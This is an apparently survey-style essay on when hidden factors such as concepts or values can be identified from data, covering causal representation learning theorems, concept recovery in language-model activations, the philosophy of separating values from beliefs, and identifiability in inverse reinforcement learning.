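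Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the two-factor case on 50 simulated data-generating processes. Models with the correct causal graph and intervention targets approximately recovered the factors, while models with the wrong ones did not. The correct model also usually fitted new data best, which suggests that a researcher could identify it without seeing the true factors. The simulations had only two observed variables, so they check the theorem more than they test whether the method is useful.

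Intervening on each factor separately would take a lot of work if there were hundreds of factors. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that about log d environments are enough for d factors if each intervention can target many factors at once. The set of environments that target a factor then distinguishes it from the others. For any two factors, some environment must target the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. With ten interventional environments, we could give each factor a different set of five, which is enough for 252 factors. Interventions on single factors would require 252 environments.

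This result depends on strong assumptions. Both the mixing and the influences between factors must be linear. Each intervention must hold its targets constant, which removes both their own randomness and the influence of their causes. The researcher must also observe the system without interventions at two noise levels, and no two factors can have the same ratio of noise variances between those levels. The researcher doesn't need to know the targets, because holding factors constant reduces the number of directions in which the data vary, and comparing the remaining directions across environments reveals which factors were held constant. Most results in this field assume unlimited data, but Lee and colleagues also prove how quickly the errors shrink as the number of samples grows.

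Real changes in circumstances rarely meet these conditions. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) aim to allow soft interventions, several targets at once, and no knowledge of which environments share a target. They point out that when each intervention targets a single factor, knowing which environments share a target amounts to knowing the targets, apart from the factors' names. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' assumption about pairs is therefore stronger than it looks.

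Ng and colleagues allow any smooth, invertible mixing function but require every factor to be a smooth function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. This assumption makes the direction of the influences recoverable. A factor that influences nothing else enters the log-density only through a squared term, so certain third derivatives of the log-density are zero for it. Ng and colleagues use these zeros to find such a factor, then set it aside and repeat the process on the rest.

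The theorem requires many environments, because the first, second and third derivatives of the log-density must change between environments in linearly independent ways. For three factors in a chain, where the first influences the second and the second influences the third, this takes 13 environments. The theorem then guarantees recovery of the whole causal graph, but some factors may stay mixed with their causes. In the chain, the first and second factors can be isolated, but the third may still be mixed with the second.

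### Predicting an environment nobody has observed

Many of these results use the same cancellation in the density ratios. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to put theorems on auxiliary variables and interventions into one framework. Any two models that agree in all the observed environments differ by a transformation of the hidden factors that preserves every log-density ratio. To prove recovery, a theorem then has to show that every such transformation is harmless.

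Yi and colleagues also prove that two models that agree in the observed environments must agree in a new one exactly when the transformation preserves the new environment's log-density ratio too. For example, suppose that in both models, the effects of two changes on the log-density add up when the changes occur together. If the models agree about each change separately, they must also agree about the combination.

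Good predictions in new environments are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a network has recovered the hidden factors. Varici and colleagues show that one can predict the effect of new combinations of single-factor interventions from the scores of the observed data alone, without recovering any hidden factors. A network could make such predictions even if its internal representation remained entangled.

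### Recovering only the chosen concepts

Many uses don't require recovering every hidden factor. In *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*, Li, Pan and Bareinboim study when chosen factors can be separated from other chosen factors, even if they stay mixed with the rest. In their example, brain recordings reflect a patient's sleep, drug treatment and seizures. Doctors who want to know how the drug affects the recordings need to separate treatment from sleep, but not necessarily from seizures. The method allows hidden factors to share unobserved causes, such as a patient's income, which can affect both sleep and treatment. However, the researcher must already know the causal graph of the hidden factors.

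Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, reduce the number of environments by recovering only n concepts. They treat a concept as a direction a in the space of hidden factors, so that an observation's level of the concept is a weighted sum of its factors, ⟨a, z⟩. An environment is a dataset filtered by one or more concepts. To build one for redness, we could estimate how red each image is, with some Gaussian error, and keep the images whose estimates match a chosen level. Compared with the unfiltered data, the log-density at z then changes by

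−(⟨a, z⟩ − b)² / 2σ² + constant,

where b is the chosen level and σ² is the variance of the error. The rest of the distribution cancels, however complicated it is.

Rajendran and colleagues prove that n + 2 environments are typically enough to recover n concepts. One environment is the unfiltered data and the other n + 1 are filtered datasets. For five concepts, seven environments are typically enough, even if there are 1,000 hidden factors, whereas an adaptation of the iVAE proof would need 2n + 1, or 11. The concepts must point in linearly independent directions, and the filters and chosen levels must vary enough. For any two concepts, some dataset must also be filtered by the first but not the second. If two concepts always appeared together in the filters, we could rotate one into the other without changing the fit.

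The theorem shows that each concept's level can be recovered up to order, scale and a constant, even if the researcher doesn't know which concepts each filter used. The researcher still needs data filtered by each concept, though the filtering can be noisy. In simulations with two to four concepts and three to eight hidden factors, the recovered levels had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones.

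Rajendran and colleagues also applied the idea to truthfulness in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open language model. An existing technique records the model's activations on true and false answers to the same questions and averages the differences. If the questions are diverse enough, differences unrelated to truth should cancel out, leaving the direction of truthfulness. Adding that direction to the activations raised the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 25.7% to 28.8%. Rajendran and colleagues gave more weight to questions similar to the current one, which raised accuracy to 29.5% but disturbed the model's other predictions more.

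This experiment doesn't test the theorem, because it assumes that the model already represents truth as a direction and relies on answers people had labelled true or false. The improvement over the existing technique is also under one percentage point.

Language models raise a further difficulty because they may represent far more concepts than their activations have dimensions. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that sparse dictionary methods, which describe each activation using a few concepts from a very long list, assume this, while most theory in the field assumes the opposite. Even the linear case is harder when there are more factors than observed variables. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) proves that one perfect intervention per factor is then not enough to recover the factors from the variances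 and covariances of the data alone. The factors must be non-Gaussian, so that other features of the distribution carry extra information.

### Factors that affect different parts of the data

Another approach makes no assumptions about the factors' distribution. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026) defines factors by how they act on the observations. Two factors are independent in this sense if they change the data in suitably different ways, even if they are strongly correlated in the population.

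In the simplest version, each factor affects its own set of observed variables. For example, two objects in a picture might control separate groups of pixels. Matthes and colleagues prove that any representation that fits the data and has this property must recover the true factors, up to order and rescaling. A factor can have several dimensions, but it must not split into smaller parts that affect separate variables, because another representation could group those parts differently.

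Another version allows overlap, as long as the true factors give the sparsest description of how the data respond to small changes. Suppose two factors each affect five observed variables, two of which they share, so the true description contains ten effects. If we replace one factor's direction with a mixture of both, the mixture affects eight variables, or six if its effects on the two shared variables cancel. Adding the other factor's five effects gives a total of at least 11, so the true factors are sparser than any mixture. If the factors shared three variables, the same replacement could leave only four effects and a total of nine, so the sparsest description might be wrong.

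Matthes and colleagues say this criterion is intractable to optimise directly, and investigate a substitute. The criterion also fails when two factors affect all the same variables, as the wish to stay dry and the expectation of rain do in the umbrella record.

### Sparse differences in behaviour

A language model's behaviour can provide information about the concepts inside it. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, propose a way to find the concepts that determine a model's behaviour without labelling any examples by concept. They imagine asking a model whether the subject of a short biography earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants and other middle earners its answer depends on the person's gender. This gives four classes of behaviour, determined by two concepts, occupation and gender.

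The method adds a small layer that compresses the model's activations into a few numbers, and trains it with two objectives. The first requires the numbers to predict the class of behaviour through a log-linear formula. The second requires examples in different classes that differ in only one of the numbers. Goyal and colleagues prove that the first objective recovers the concepts up to an invertible linear map and a constant, which leaves them mixed. Adding the second objective separates them, up to order and scale.

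The proof assumes that, for every concept, there are two classes of behaviour where changing that concept alone can move some examples from one class to the other, but changing any other single concept never can. The umbrella example breaks this assumption if we sort people by whether they usually take the umbrella, because changing either a value or a belief can move someone between the classes.

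Goyal and colleagues tested the method on real biographies, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, another open language model. The method scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 means that every learned number tracks a single concept. A version trained to predict behaviour and reconstruct its input, but without the sparsity objective, scored 0.05. Sparse autoencoders, a common dictionary method, scored 0.49 with the two features that best predicted behaviour, and 0.76 with features chosen using the true concepts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders, which aren't trained to predict a particular behaviour. The researchers also simulated the behaviour from the true occupations and genders, so the sparsity assumption held by design.

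In a case study of real behaviour, Goyal and colleagues sorted prompts by how likely Llama was to refuse them and learned two numbers from its activations. When plotted, harmful, harmless and borderline prompts differed along separate axes, which the researchers interpret as harmfulness and topic. The result is suggestive, but nobody knows the true concepts behind refusals, and the researchers acknowledge that the sparsity assumption is hard to verify.

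### What each result requires

The table lists the main results, where d is the number of hidden factors and n is the number of chosen concepts. In each case, "recovered" means recovered up to a change of order and scale.

| Result | Data needed | Main assumptions | What it recovers | What happens if an assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | dk + 1 values of u | Factors independent given u; u changes them in enough different ways | Every factor | If u shifts only Gaussian means, rotations still fit. If the factors depend on each other given u, the proof doesn't apply. |
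| Squires and colleagues | Ordinary data and d perfect interventions | Linear mixing and linear influences | Every factor and the causal graph | If a factor has no intervention, rival models may fit. Soft interventions reveal only which factors are upstream. |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Ordinary data and d perfect interventions | Gaussian factors with linear influences | Every factor and the causal graph | Soft interventions reveal at most which factors are upstream. |
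| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Two perfect interventions per factor, in known pairs | Known number of factors; the paired interventions differ everywhere | Every factor and the causal graph | Where the paired interventions on several factors coincide, those factors can be mixed. |
| Lee and colleagues | About log d environments with many targets each, and two noise levels | Linear mixing and linear influences; distinct signatures and noise ratios | Every factor, the causal graph and the targets | Without distinct signatures, the guarantee is lost. If noise ratios match, undisturbed data can't separate the noise terms. |
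| Ng and colleagues | Many varied environments, such as 13 for a chain of three factors | Additive Gaussian noise; linearly independent changes | The causal graph, and factors that may stay mixed with some causes | Without the noise assumption, earlier results leave more factors mixed and some directions of influence unknown. |
| Rajendran and colleagues | Unfiltered data and n + 1 filtered datasets | Concepts are directions; filters have Gaussian error and vary enough | The n chosen concepts | Concepts that always share a filter can be rotated into each other. |
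| Matthes and colleagues | One environment | Factors act on the data in suitably different ways | Every factor or block of factors | If effects overlap too much, a mixture can be as sparse as the truth. |
| Goyal and colleagues | Activations and classes of behaviour | Log-linear behaviour; each concept alone separates some pair of classes | The concepts behind the behaviour | If two concepts can cause the same change, they may stay mixed. |

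## Do people have values that are separate from their beliefs?

The theorems on recovering hidden factors assume that the factors exist. They show when a researcher could find a value factor in data from people who have one, but not whether people have one. If a person's values are partly made up of their beliefs, better data and more interventions won't isolate the values.

Suppose Maya wants to help her friend Leo, who has lost his job. She sends him long messages of career advice, but they make him feel worse, and he would much rather she visited. Maya seems to have a kind wish and a false belief, but her values and beliefs may depend on each other in at least three ways. First, she can think about Leo's happiness only through her own concept of it. Second, she wants to send advice only because she believes it helps. Third, she may believe it helps because she enjoys giving it.

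### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what a person's wishes refer to outside their own head. He uses an ideally rational agent as a stand-in for the person, so the difficulty doesn't come from mistakes or biases. His argument has four main premises:

1. People care about the world itself, including parts they will never observe. Maya wants Leo to be happy, and tricking her into thinking he is happy wouldn't give her what she wants.
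2. Most of what people care about is hidden from them. Maya sees Leo's face and infers his mood, but a smile may be a grimace. His mood is a latent variable in her world model.
3. People pick out what they care about with high-level concepts, such as "friend" or "tree". They had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.
4. Some of these concepts may match nothing in the world or in anyone else's model of it. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and there may be no ghosts.

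Wentworth concludes that a person's utility is a function of the latent variables in their own world model. He therefore calls it a type error (a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input) to ask whether their values are "actually satisfied" outside that model.

The expected utility formula represents a person's beliefs and values as separate functions, P and U, but both apply to states of the world as that person's own model describes them. If someone's confidence in ghosts falls from 90% to 10%, P changes and U can stay the same. If they move to a world model without ghosts, U loses one of its inputs. In this account, values depend on which concepts a person has, but need not depend on how probable they think things are.

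An assistant that adopts a person's world model will also adopt its errors. If the assistant uses a better model instead, the person's utility function may not be defined in it. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to those in the person's model, if any do.

Wentworth considers two ways around this problem. The assistant could ask people to rank pictures of possible worlds, but people would mark down the worlds where they noticed mass graves, and the assistant might learn that they prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. It could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but people can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions don't fit their world model at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a premodern thinker's. Watching behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because even a perfectly rational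 person's choices don't show how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices don't affect.

A value factor could still exist. People who share the concept of a friend's happiness could differ in how much they care about it, independently of how likely they think it is. But the factor would have no meaning by itself. If a network stored the number 10 for the value Maya puts on Leo's happiness, a researcher would still need the part of the network that represents Leo's happiness to interpret the 10. Recovery theorems also assume that the same fixed list of factors generates everyone's data, but someone who cares about ghosts has a factor that someone who has never heard of them lacks.

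### Which concepts carry over

Ghosts are an extreme case. Wentworth points out that even an alien could recognise trees, because the pattern recurs in many places and examining one tree helps to predict others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalise this idea as a theorem in *Natural Latents*.

Suppose Maya and an assistant make the same predictions about Leo's messages and his sleep, but may explain them with different hidden variables. In each explanation, once the hidden variables are known, Leo's messages must give no further help in predicting his sleep, and vice versa. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Maya's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the assistant's, whatever variable the assistant uses, if and only if Maya's variable can be worked out from the messages alone and also from the sleep alone. They call such a variable a natural latent.

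In the proof, any link between messages and sleep must pass through the assistant's variables. If we can work out Maya's variable from either set alone, it is part of that link, so the assistant's variables determine it. The converse assumes that the assistant's variables determine Maya's, whichever variables the assistant uses. The assistant might use the messages as its hidden variable, since they account for their own link with sleep, so Maya's variable must be a function of the messages alone. It might instead use sleep, so Maya's variable must be a function of sleep alone too.

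Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is temperature. Two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so either one reveals it, and they have nothing else in common. Leo's mood may not be a natural latent, because if he writes cheerful messages to hide how he feels, the messages alone don't reveal it. The assistant might still have an equivalent of Maya's concept, but she would have no guarantee that it does. The theorem tolerates small errors in its conditions, but Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist.

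They also argue that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already singled out what the words might refer to. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and different networks develop similar representations. This is good evidence of convergence on concepts like trees and cars, but weaker evidence for concepts like dignity or a good life, where people disagree about what the word covers. Many of the networks also learned from human writing, so their agreement with people doesn't show that an independent mind would form the same concepts.

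### Wants that depend on beliefs

Maya's wish to send advice depends on her beliefs in a more familiar way, because advice is only a means to an end. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, separates the two parts of such a want. The total value V of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r plus the difference the person thinks it makes to other outcomes:

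V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

Here ¬ means "not", and P gives the person's own probabilities. Suppose Maya values Leo feeling better at 10 units and him not feeling better at 0, and places no intrinsic value on advice or visits. She correctly believes he has a 30% chance of feeling better if she does nothing.

| Action | Chance Leo feels better, according to Maya | Real chance | V with Maya's beliefs | V with the real chances |
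|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send advice | 80% | 20% | 5 | −1 |
| Visit | 50% | 90% | 2 | 6 |

Correcting her beliefs reverses what she wants to do but doesn't change r. Instrumental wants are therefore compatible with a value factor, even one that is statistically independent of beliefs, but V can't be that factor. Across a population, people who believe advice works will tend to want to give it, even if their intrinsic values are unrelated to that belief.

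De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning often confuses the two. For example, given a record of Miriam getting a flu vaccination, a method might assign a reward to being vaccinated, even though she values it only as protection against flu. The method could not then infer that she wants to avoid flu, or that she would skip the vaccination if she thought she was immune.

He also thinks the structure of wants makes them easier to learn. People care about far more than they show in their behaviour, but an observer who knows someone's basic values and beliefs can work out many of their other wants, including wants about catastrophes that have never happened. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. He therefore disagrees with the many researchers who assume that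 human values are too messy to predict from a small sample.

The argument shows that many values follow from others, but not that the basic ones are few or simple. It is easy to predict that someone wants to avoid being stung, because nearly everyone does, but much harder to predict what the cousin thinks about euthanasia. These predictions also require knowing the person's beliefs, which makes it more important to separate beliefs from values. It may also be hard to find where r begins. Maya values Leo's feeling better partly because she expects it to last, so this outcome is no more separate from belief than Broome's refreshing swim.

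*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulation to show how an observer can misjudge a person's preferences by ignoring what that person fails to notice. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but buildings surround the bakery. She doesn't realise that some are unlocked and she could walk through them, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows this would infer that she prefers fast food.

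Rane and colleagues built this situation into three small mazes. The simulated walker who ignored the shortcuts reached the preferred goal in only one of them. A standard method that estimated only rewards inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred the other goal. A method that estimated both rewards and the walker's beliefs about the maze identified the preference correctly. When 100 people judged the same routes, their answers were much closer to those of the joint method.

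The possible cost of the error is large. Rane and colleagues bound the difference in performance between the two methods by

γR/(1 − γ)² × D,

where R is the largest reward and D measures how far the person's picture of the effects of actions departs from the truth. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, shifting five percentage points of probability from one result of an action to another gives D = 0.1, and the bound is 9. The most that anyone could earn in total is 10.

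The maze simulations are good evidence for estimating values and beliefs together. They aren't evidence that people's values and beliefs are separate, because the simulated walkers had separate rewards and world models by design. They also don't test the pointers problem, because a walker who overlooks a shortcut still has the same concept of the goal as the other walkers.

### Beliefs that depend on wants

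Values can also influence beliefs. If Maya enjoys giving advice, she may convince herself that it works. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, gives the example of people who reject evidence because it threatens their political values. The usual model treats such cases as noise on top of separate beliefs and values. Conjecture objects that this model needs more noise and more parameters for every newly discovered bias, and suggests that people's values, beliefs and ways of deciding are entangled and don't exist independently.

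Wishful thinking by itself rules out statistical independence between values and beliefs, but it doesn't rule out a separate value factor, because Maya's enjoyment can cause her belief only if the two are different things. Methods based on interventions can allow one factor to influence another, but they usually assume that the influences don't form a loop. This assumption may fail for Maya, since her enjoyment of giving advice may strengthen her belief that it works, which may make her enjoy giving it more. A researcher could avoid the loop by treating today's belief and tomorrow's enjoyment as separate factors, but would need data that follow her over time.

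Conjecture also says that people can, with effort, separate their beliefs from their values, at least on a particular question. When a colleague criticises your idea, you may get defensive because it is yours, but you can set that feeling aside and consider the objections. If Conjecture is right, the degree of separation may vary from one decision to the next, and a method that works on careful decisions could fail on hasty ones.

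### Learning one's own values

People often say, "I thought I wanted that job, but it turned out to be dull". In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) take such remarks literally, as reports of a mistaken belief about one's own values. It is unclear what could count as evidence for such beliefs, since facts about the world don't seem to show what anyone should want. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the brain's reward signals are the evidence.

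They illustrate this with escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it, enjoys the taste and concludes that they value it. They learn that it consists of ant larvae, feel disgusted and lower their estimate of how much they value it. Then they hear that it is healthy and raise the estimate again, without any reward signal, because they already value health. Finally they reflect that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths, which would have produced the disgust whatever their values were. The disgust is therefore weaker evidence about their values than they thought, so they partly reverse the earlier reduction.

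If this account is right, people act on estimates of their own values, and those estimates are beliefs. A method that recovered a "value" factor from choices would at best recover the estimate, which changes as the person learns facts, even though the values could stay fixed. But in a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell call human values "fictional", in the sense that we can learn about them as we can about a character in a novel, but can see them only through reward signals. It is then unclear what would make one estimate more accurate than another, beyond fitting those signals well.

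The same events also have a simpler description. Someone who finds a new food disappointing may have learned about the food, and a teenager who gives up an ideal may have changed their values without discovering anything. Wentworth and Lorell predict that learning about an innate aversion should make people discount the feelings it causes, which could help to decide between the two descriptions. They support this prediction with everyday remarks and the escamoles example, but no experiment.

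### Values in the way people divide up possibilities

Reward looks like the best candidate for a value that doesn't depend on any particular world model. Utility is assigned to outcomes, which people must describe using their beliefs, whereas a reward in reinforcement learning is just a number received at a certain time. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, accepts that reward is separable in this way but argues that a person's values include more than reward.

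People can't consider every possibility, so they divide their options into a few broad categories. Aronowitz calls this division the state space and argues that it contains values of its own. Masha, for example, grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?", which changes what she eats. Hamza cares about birds and always picks the option he thinks will harm them least. But he compares windows by their number of panes, although he knows their coating matters more to birds. If reward determines what people value, Hamza values birds and thinks about windows badly, but on Aronowitz's view he is ambivalent about birds.

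The argument has two steps. The first, that people's divisions don't simply follow from their current rewards, has fairly good evidence. In one experiment, French speakers watching a film tended to mark a new event when something changed direction, but German speakers didn't. French tends to use a new verb for such a change, while German can cover the whole movement with one verb. The second step, that the divisions are part of what a person values, is more doubtful. A habit left over from an earlier life can affect Masha's lunch even if she no longer cares about it. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether people's past values survive in their present divisions.

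The second step matters because, if Aronowitz is right, one feature of the mind both describes the world and expresses values. Maya's habit of asking "what should I tell Leo?" and never "should I write or visit?" would reflect both her world model and what she cares for. A value block would be incomplete without this habit, but including it would bring in part of her world model. That would rule out a clean value factor, even if the factor didn't have to be statistically independent. Separating out reward wouldn't solve the problem either, because a series of numbers doesn't show what the person found rewarding.

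### Is the division itself real?

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), Wei Dai asks why human preferences should divide into beliefs and values. Dividing them into a probability function and a utility function requires that what someone prefers in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. For example, whether you would rather have an apple or an orange if a coin lands heads shouldn't depend on which fruit you would get on tails. People seem to roughly satisfy this condition, which Dai finds puzzling. Since other pairs of beliefs and values would fit the same preferences, Dai raises the possibility that the usual division is an accident of human evolution, without claiming that this is likely.

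He also suggests an explanation in the comments. People who start from the same assumptions can share conclusions without sharing all the evidence. Leo's sister, for example, can tell Maya that he is lonely. Evolution may therefore have favoured minds that agree about facts as far as possible and differ mainly in what they want. This would give a researcher a reason to prefer one division over the others, but it could also lead them to record real disagreements about facts as differences in values.

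Another exchange under Dai's post illustrates how the division between values and beliefs may not correspond to much in a simple brain. In the example, someone hurts a dog whenever it barks, and the dog stops barking. One commenter says the dog now values barking less. Another says its values haven't changed, but it now believes barking leads to pain. The first replies that the experience may just have weakened a connection between neurons, which isn't clearly a value or a belief.

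Some neuroscientists and philosophers try to explain behaviour without treating beliefs and desires as separate kinds of state. Predictive processing theories hold that perception and action both reduce the gap between what the brain predicts and what the senses report. The brain can revise the prediction, which resembles forming a belief, or move the body to make the prediction come true, which resembles acting on a desire. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) object that explaining behaviour requires both kinds of state. Beliefs should change to fit the world, while desires are fulfilled when the world changes to fit them.

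*Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) develops a related objection. A single prediction can act as a belief or as a desire, depending on how much weight the brain gives it relative to the senses. But giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the senses, so the prediction can't act as both at once. Maya can expect Leo to stay miserable while wanting him to recover, which seems to require two representations.

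Defenders of the predictive approach have answered in different ways. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) argues that the dichotomy is unnecessary and redefines desire as a series of inferences that begins with the agent's feelings and ends with how much confidence to place in a course of action. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) say that certain predictions, which take priority over the rest, play the role of desire.

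The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about the philosophy. *Active Inference* (2026) describes a standard formal version of the approach, in which one set of probabilities represents what the agent thinks is true and another represents what it prefers to observe. Both sets can be called beliefs, but they are still separate, so a researcher could look for the second. However, by Wentworth's first premise, preferences about observations are the wrong kind of value, since an agent that only wanted to see Leo smiling would be content with a convincing photograph.

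## What observations or experiments could isolate a person's values?

If people do have values separate from their beliefs, a researcher trying to identify those values needs data in which one varies without the other. The theorems on hidden factors suggest looking for changes in circumstances that affect some causes of behaviour but not others. In the umbrella example, two such changes are nearly enough to separate values from beliefs.

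### Solving the umbrella example

The person takes the umbrella on 73% of mornings, which is a log-odds of 1. Setting c = 1 fixes the unit of measurement. Suppose we swap the umbrella for one that is twice as much bother to carry, which raises c from 1 to 2, and the person now takes it on half of all mornings, a log-odds of 0. We then have two equations:

β(qv − 1) = 1 and β(qv − 2) = 0.

Subtracting the second from the first gives β = 1, so qv = 2. This test measures how reliably the person chooses, but it can't separate q from v.

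Next, we bring back the light umbrella and give the person a forecast they trust, which sets q to 0.9. They now take the umbrella on 93% of mornings, a log-odds of 2.6. So 0.9v − 1 = 2.6, which gives v = 4. Since qv was 2 before the forecast, the original q was 0.5.

| Reading | Usual morning | Heavier umbrella | Trusted 90% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73% | 50% | 93% |
| Doubts the rain | 73% | 50% | 99.8% |
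| Erratic chooser | 73% | 62% | 90% |
| Mirror image | 73% | 50% | 93% |

Neither test rules out the mirror-image person. That person enjoys the extra weight, so c falls from −1 to −2, and the log-odds fall just as they do for the baseline person. More tests of this kind wouldn't distinguish the two people, because they measure only the products βc = 1 and βv = 4, which are the same for both.

To rule out the mirror image, we have to assume that the person dislikes carrying the umbrella, so that c is positive. This assumption is normative but modest, since it concerns only the umbrella's weight. Because the tests measure v relative to c, fixing the sign of c also settles whether the person loves or hates getting wet.

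### When the other assumptions fail

The solution also assumed that the person fully trusted the forecast, that the tests didn't change how they plan or what they value, and that the heavier umbrella was exactly twice the bother. The table shows what a researcher would infer about the baseline person, whose true v is 4 and true q is 0.5, if one of these assumptions were wrong.

| What really happens | Log-odds, heavier umbrella | Log-odds, forecast | Inferred v | Inferred q |
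|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0 | 2.6 | 4 | 0.5 |
| The forecast moves q only to 0.7 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.64 |
| The forecast makes the person more careful (β = 1.5) | 0 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 0.37 |
| The forecast mentions icy rain, which raises v to 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 5 | 0.4 |
| The heavier umbrella is only 1.5 times the bother | 0.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 0.44 |

Further tests can catch some of these errors. If we offer the heavier umbrella together with the forecast, the log-odds should fall by 1, as they did without the forecast, but they fall by 1.5 for the person whom the forecast made more careful. The person who only half trusts the forecast passes this test, but we could detect them with a forecast of a 10% chance of rain. It would move their q to 0.3 and their log-odds to 0.2, whereas a researcher who had inferred v = 3.1 would expect log-odds of −0.7.

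Checking that a person's values stayed the same is harder, because if values can change with every forecast, some set of values will fit any results.

### The same person in two environments

People's choices often affect which options they will have later, so a researcher must separate the reward for an action from the value of where it leads. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two environments are usually enough to do this. With β set to 1, the softmax rule gives

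log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s),

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. In one environment, we could choose any values V and find a reward function r to match. But if the same person acts in two environments, r is the same in both, and subtracting one equation from the other removes it. What remains is one equation for each combination of state and action, and two unknown values for each state. With ten states and three actions, that makes 30 equations and 20 unknowns.

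The theorem requires the two environments to differ enough that the equations determine V in at least one of them, up to a constant. Then either exactly one reward function fits both environments, up to a constant, or none does, which shows that an assumption was wrong.

Closing the path to the café meets this condition. For the person who wants the coffee, it lowers the log-odds of walking from 0.77 to −1, and −1 is the reward for the walk itself. The prospect of reaching the café must therefore have added 1.77, which implies a reward of 4 there.

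The experiment identifies the person who enjoys the walk, but not the one who doubts the café is open or the one who is impatient. Both behave exactly like the person who wants the coffee, before and after the closure, although their reward at the café is 7.5. Cao and colleagues assume that the researcher already knows the discount factor and how random the person's choices are. They also take the transition probabilities from what actually happens, so the method requires the person's beliefs to be correct. A researcher who applied it to the doubter would mistake a false belief for a weaker desire.

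The environments also need to differ a lot. Cao and colleagues note that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in estimating behaviour become large errors in the reward. Suppose the path became unreliable instead of closing, so that one walk in ten ended back at home. The person who wants the coffee would walk 65% of the time and the person who enjoys the walk 69%, compared with 27% and 73% if it closed. Telling them apart would take roughly 200 times as many observations as after a full closure.

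A researcher who can choose the environments can avoid such weak comparisons. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that if the researcher can impose any transition probabilities, a small number of experiments recovers the reward as fully as theory allows. If the researcher must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy.

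A deadline can sometimes replace a second environment. As the deadline approaches, a person has less future to plan for, so their behaviour changes even if their rewards stay the same. Cao and colleagues prove that these changes can identify the reward up to a constant if the researcher knows what the person gets at the deadline, every state is reachable, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied futures. The person's rewards also mustn't drift as they get tired.

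### People with different planning horizons

Observing two people who want the same thing but differ in patience can serve the same purpose as observing behavior in two environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this to work when the two agents share a reward function and face the same transition probabilities but have different discount factors. The researcher has to know both discount factors.

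*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) drops that requirement. In one simulated task, agents chose between rewards that differed in size and likelihood. With two agents, each pair of discount factors the researchers tried had a reward function that explained the behaviour perfectly, but about 40% of these functions made poor predictions in new tasks. With three agents, only the true discount factors had a reward function that fit, and the same was true in two other simulated tasks.

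The third agent helps because each new agent adds more equations than unknowns. With ten states and three actions, another agent adds 30 equations but only ten unknown values and a discount factor. Rawat and Rust overstate the result when they say it shows that different horizons identify both rewards and discount factors. Yao and colleagues leave the general conditions to future work, and they note that real algorithms match behaviour only approximately, so more reward functions will fit.

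The bigger problem for isolating values is that Yao and colleagues' method assumes everyone has the same reward function. They mention intensive care, where some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others. Their method would attribute this to differences in patience, even if one doctor cared more about avoiding infections and another about not having to put the tube back. It would be safer to study one person whose planning horizon changes while their values don't, though that may be hard to arrange.

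### Known payoffs

In some settings, a researcher can be fairly sure what people want and can use this to find out what they believe. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studied whether professional players aim their serves to the receiver's left, right or body. In the standard theory of such games, every serving strategy should give the same chance of winning the service game. The data contradicted this, and most elite servers could have won significantly more often with a better strategy.

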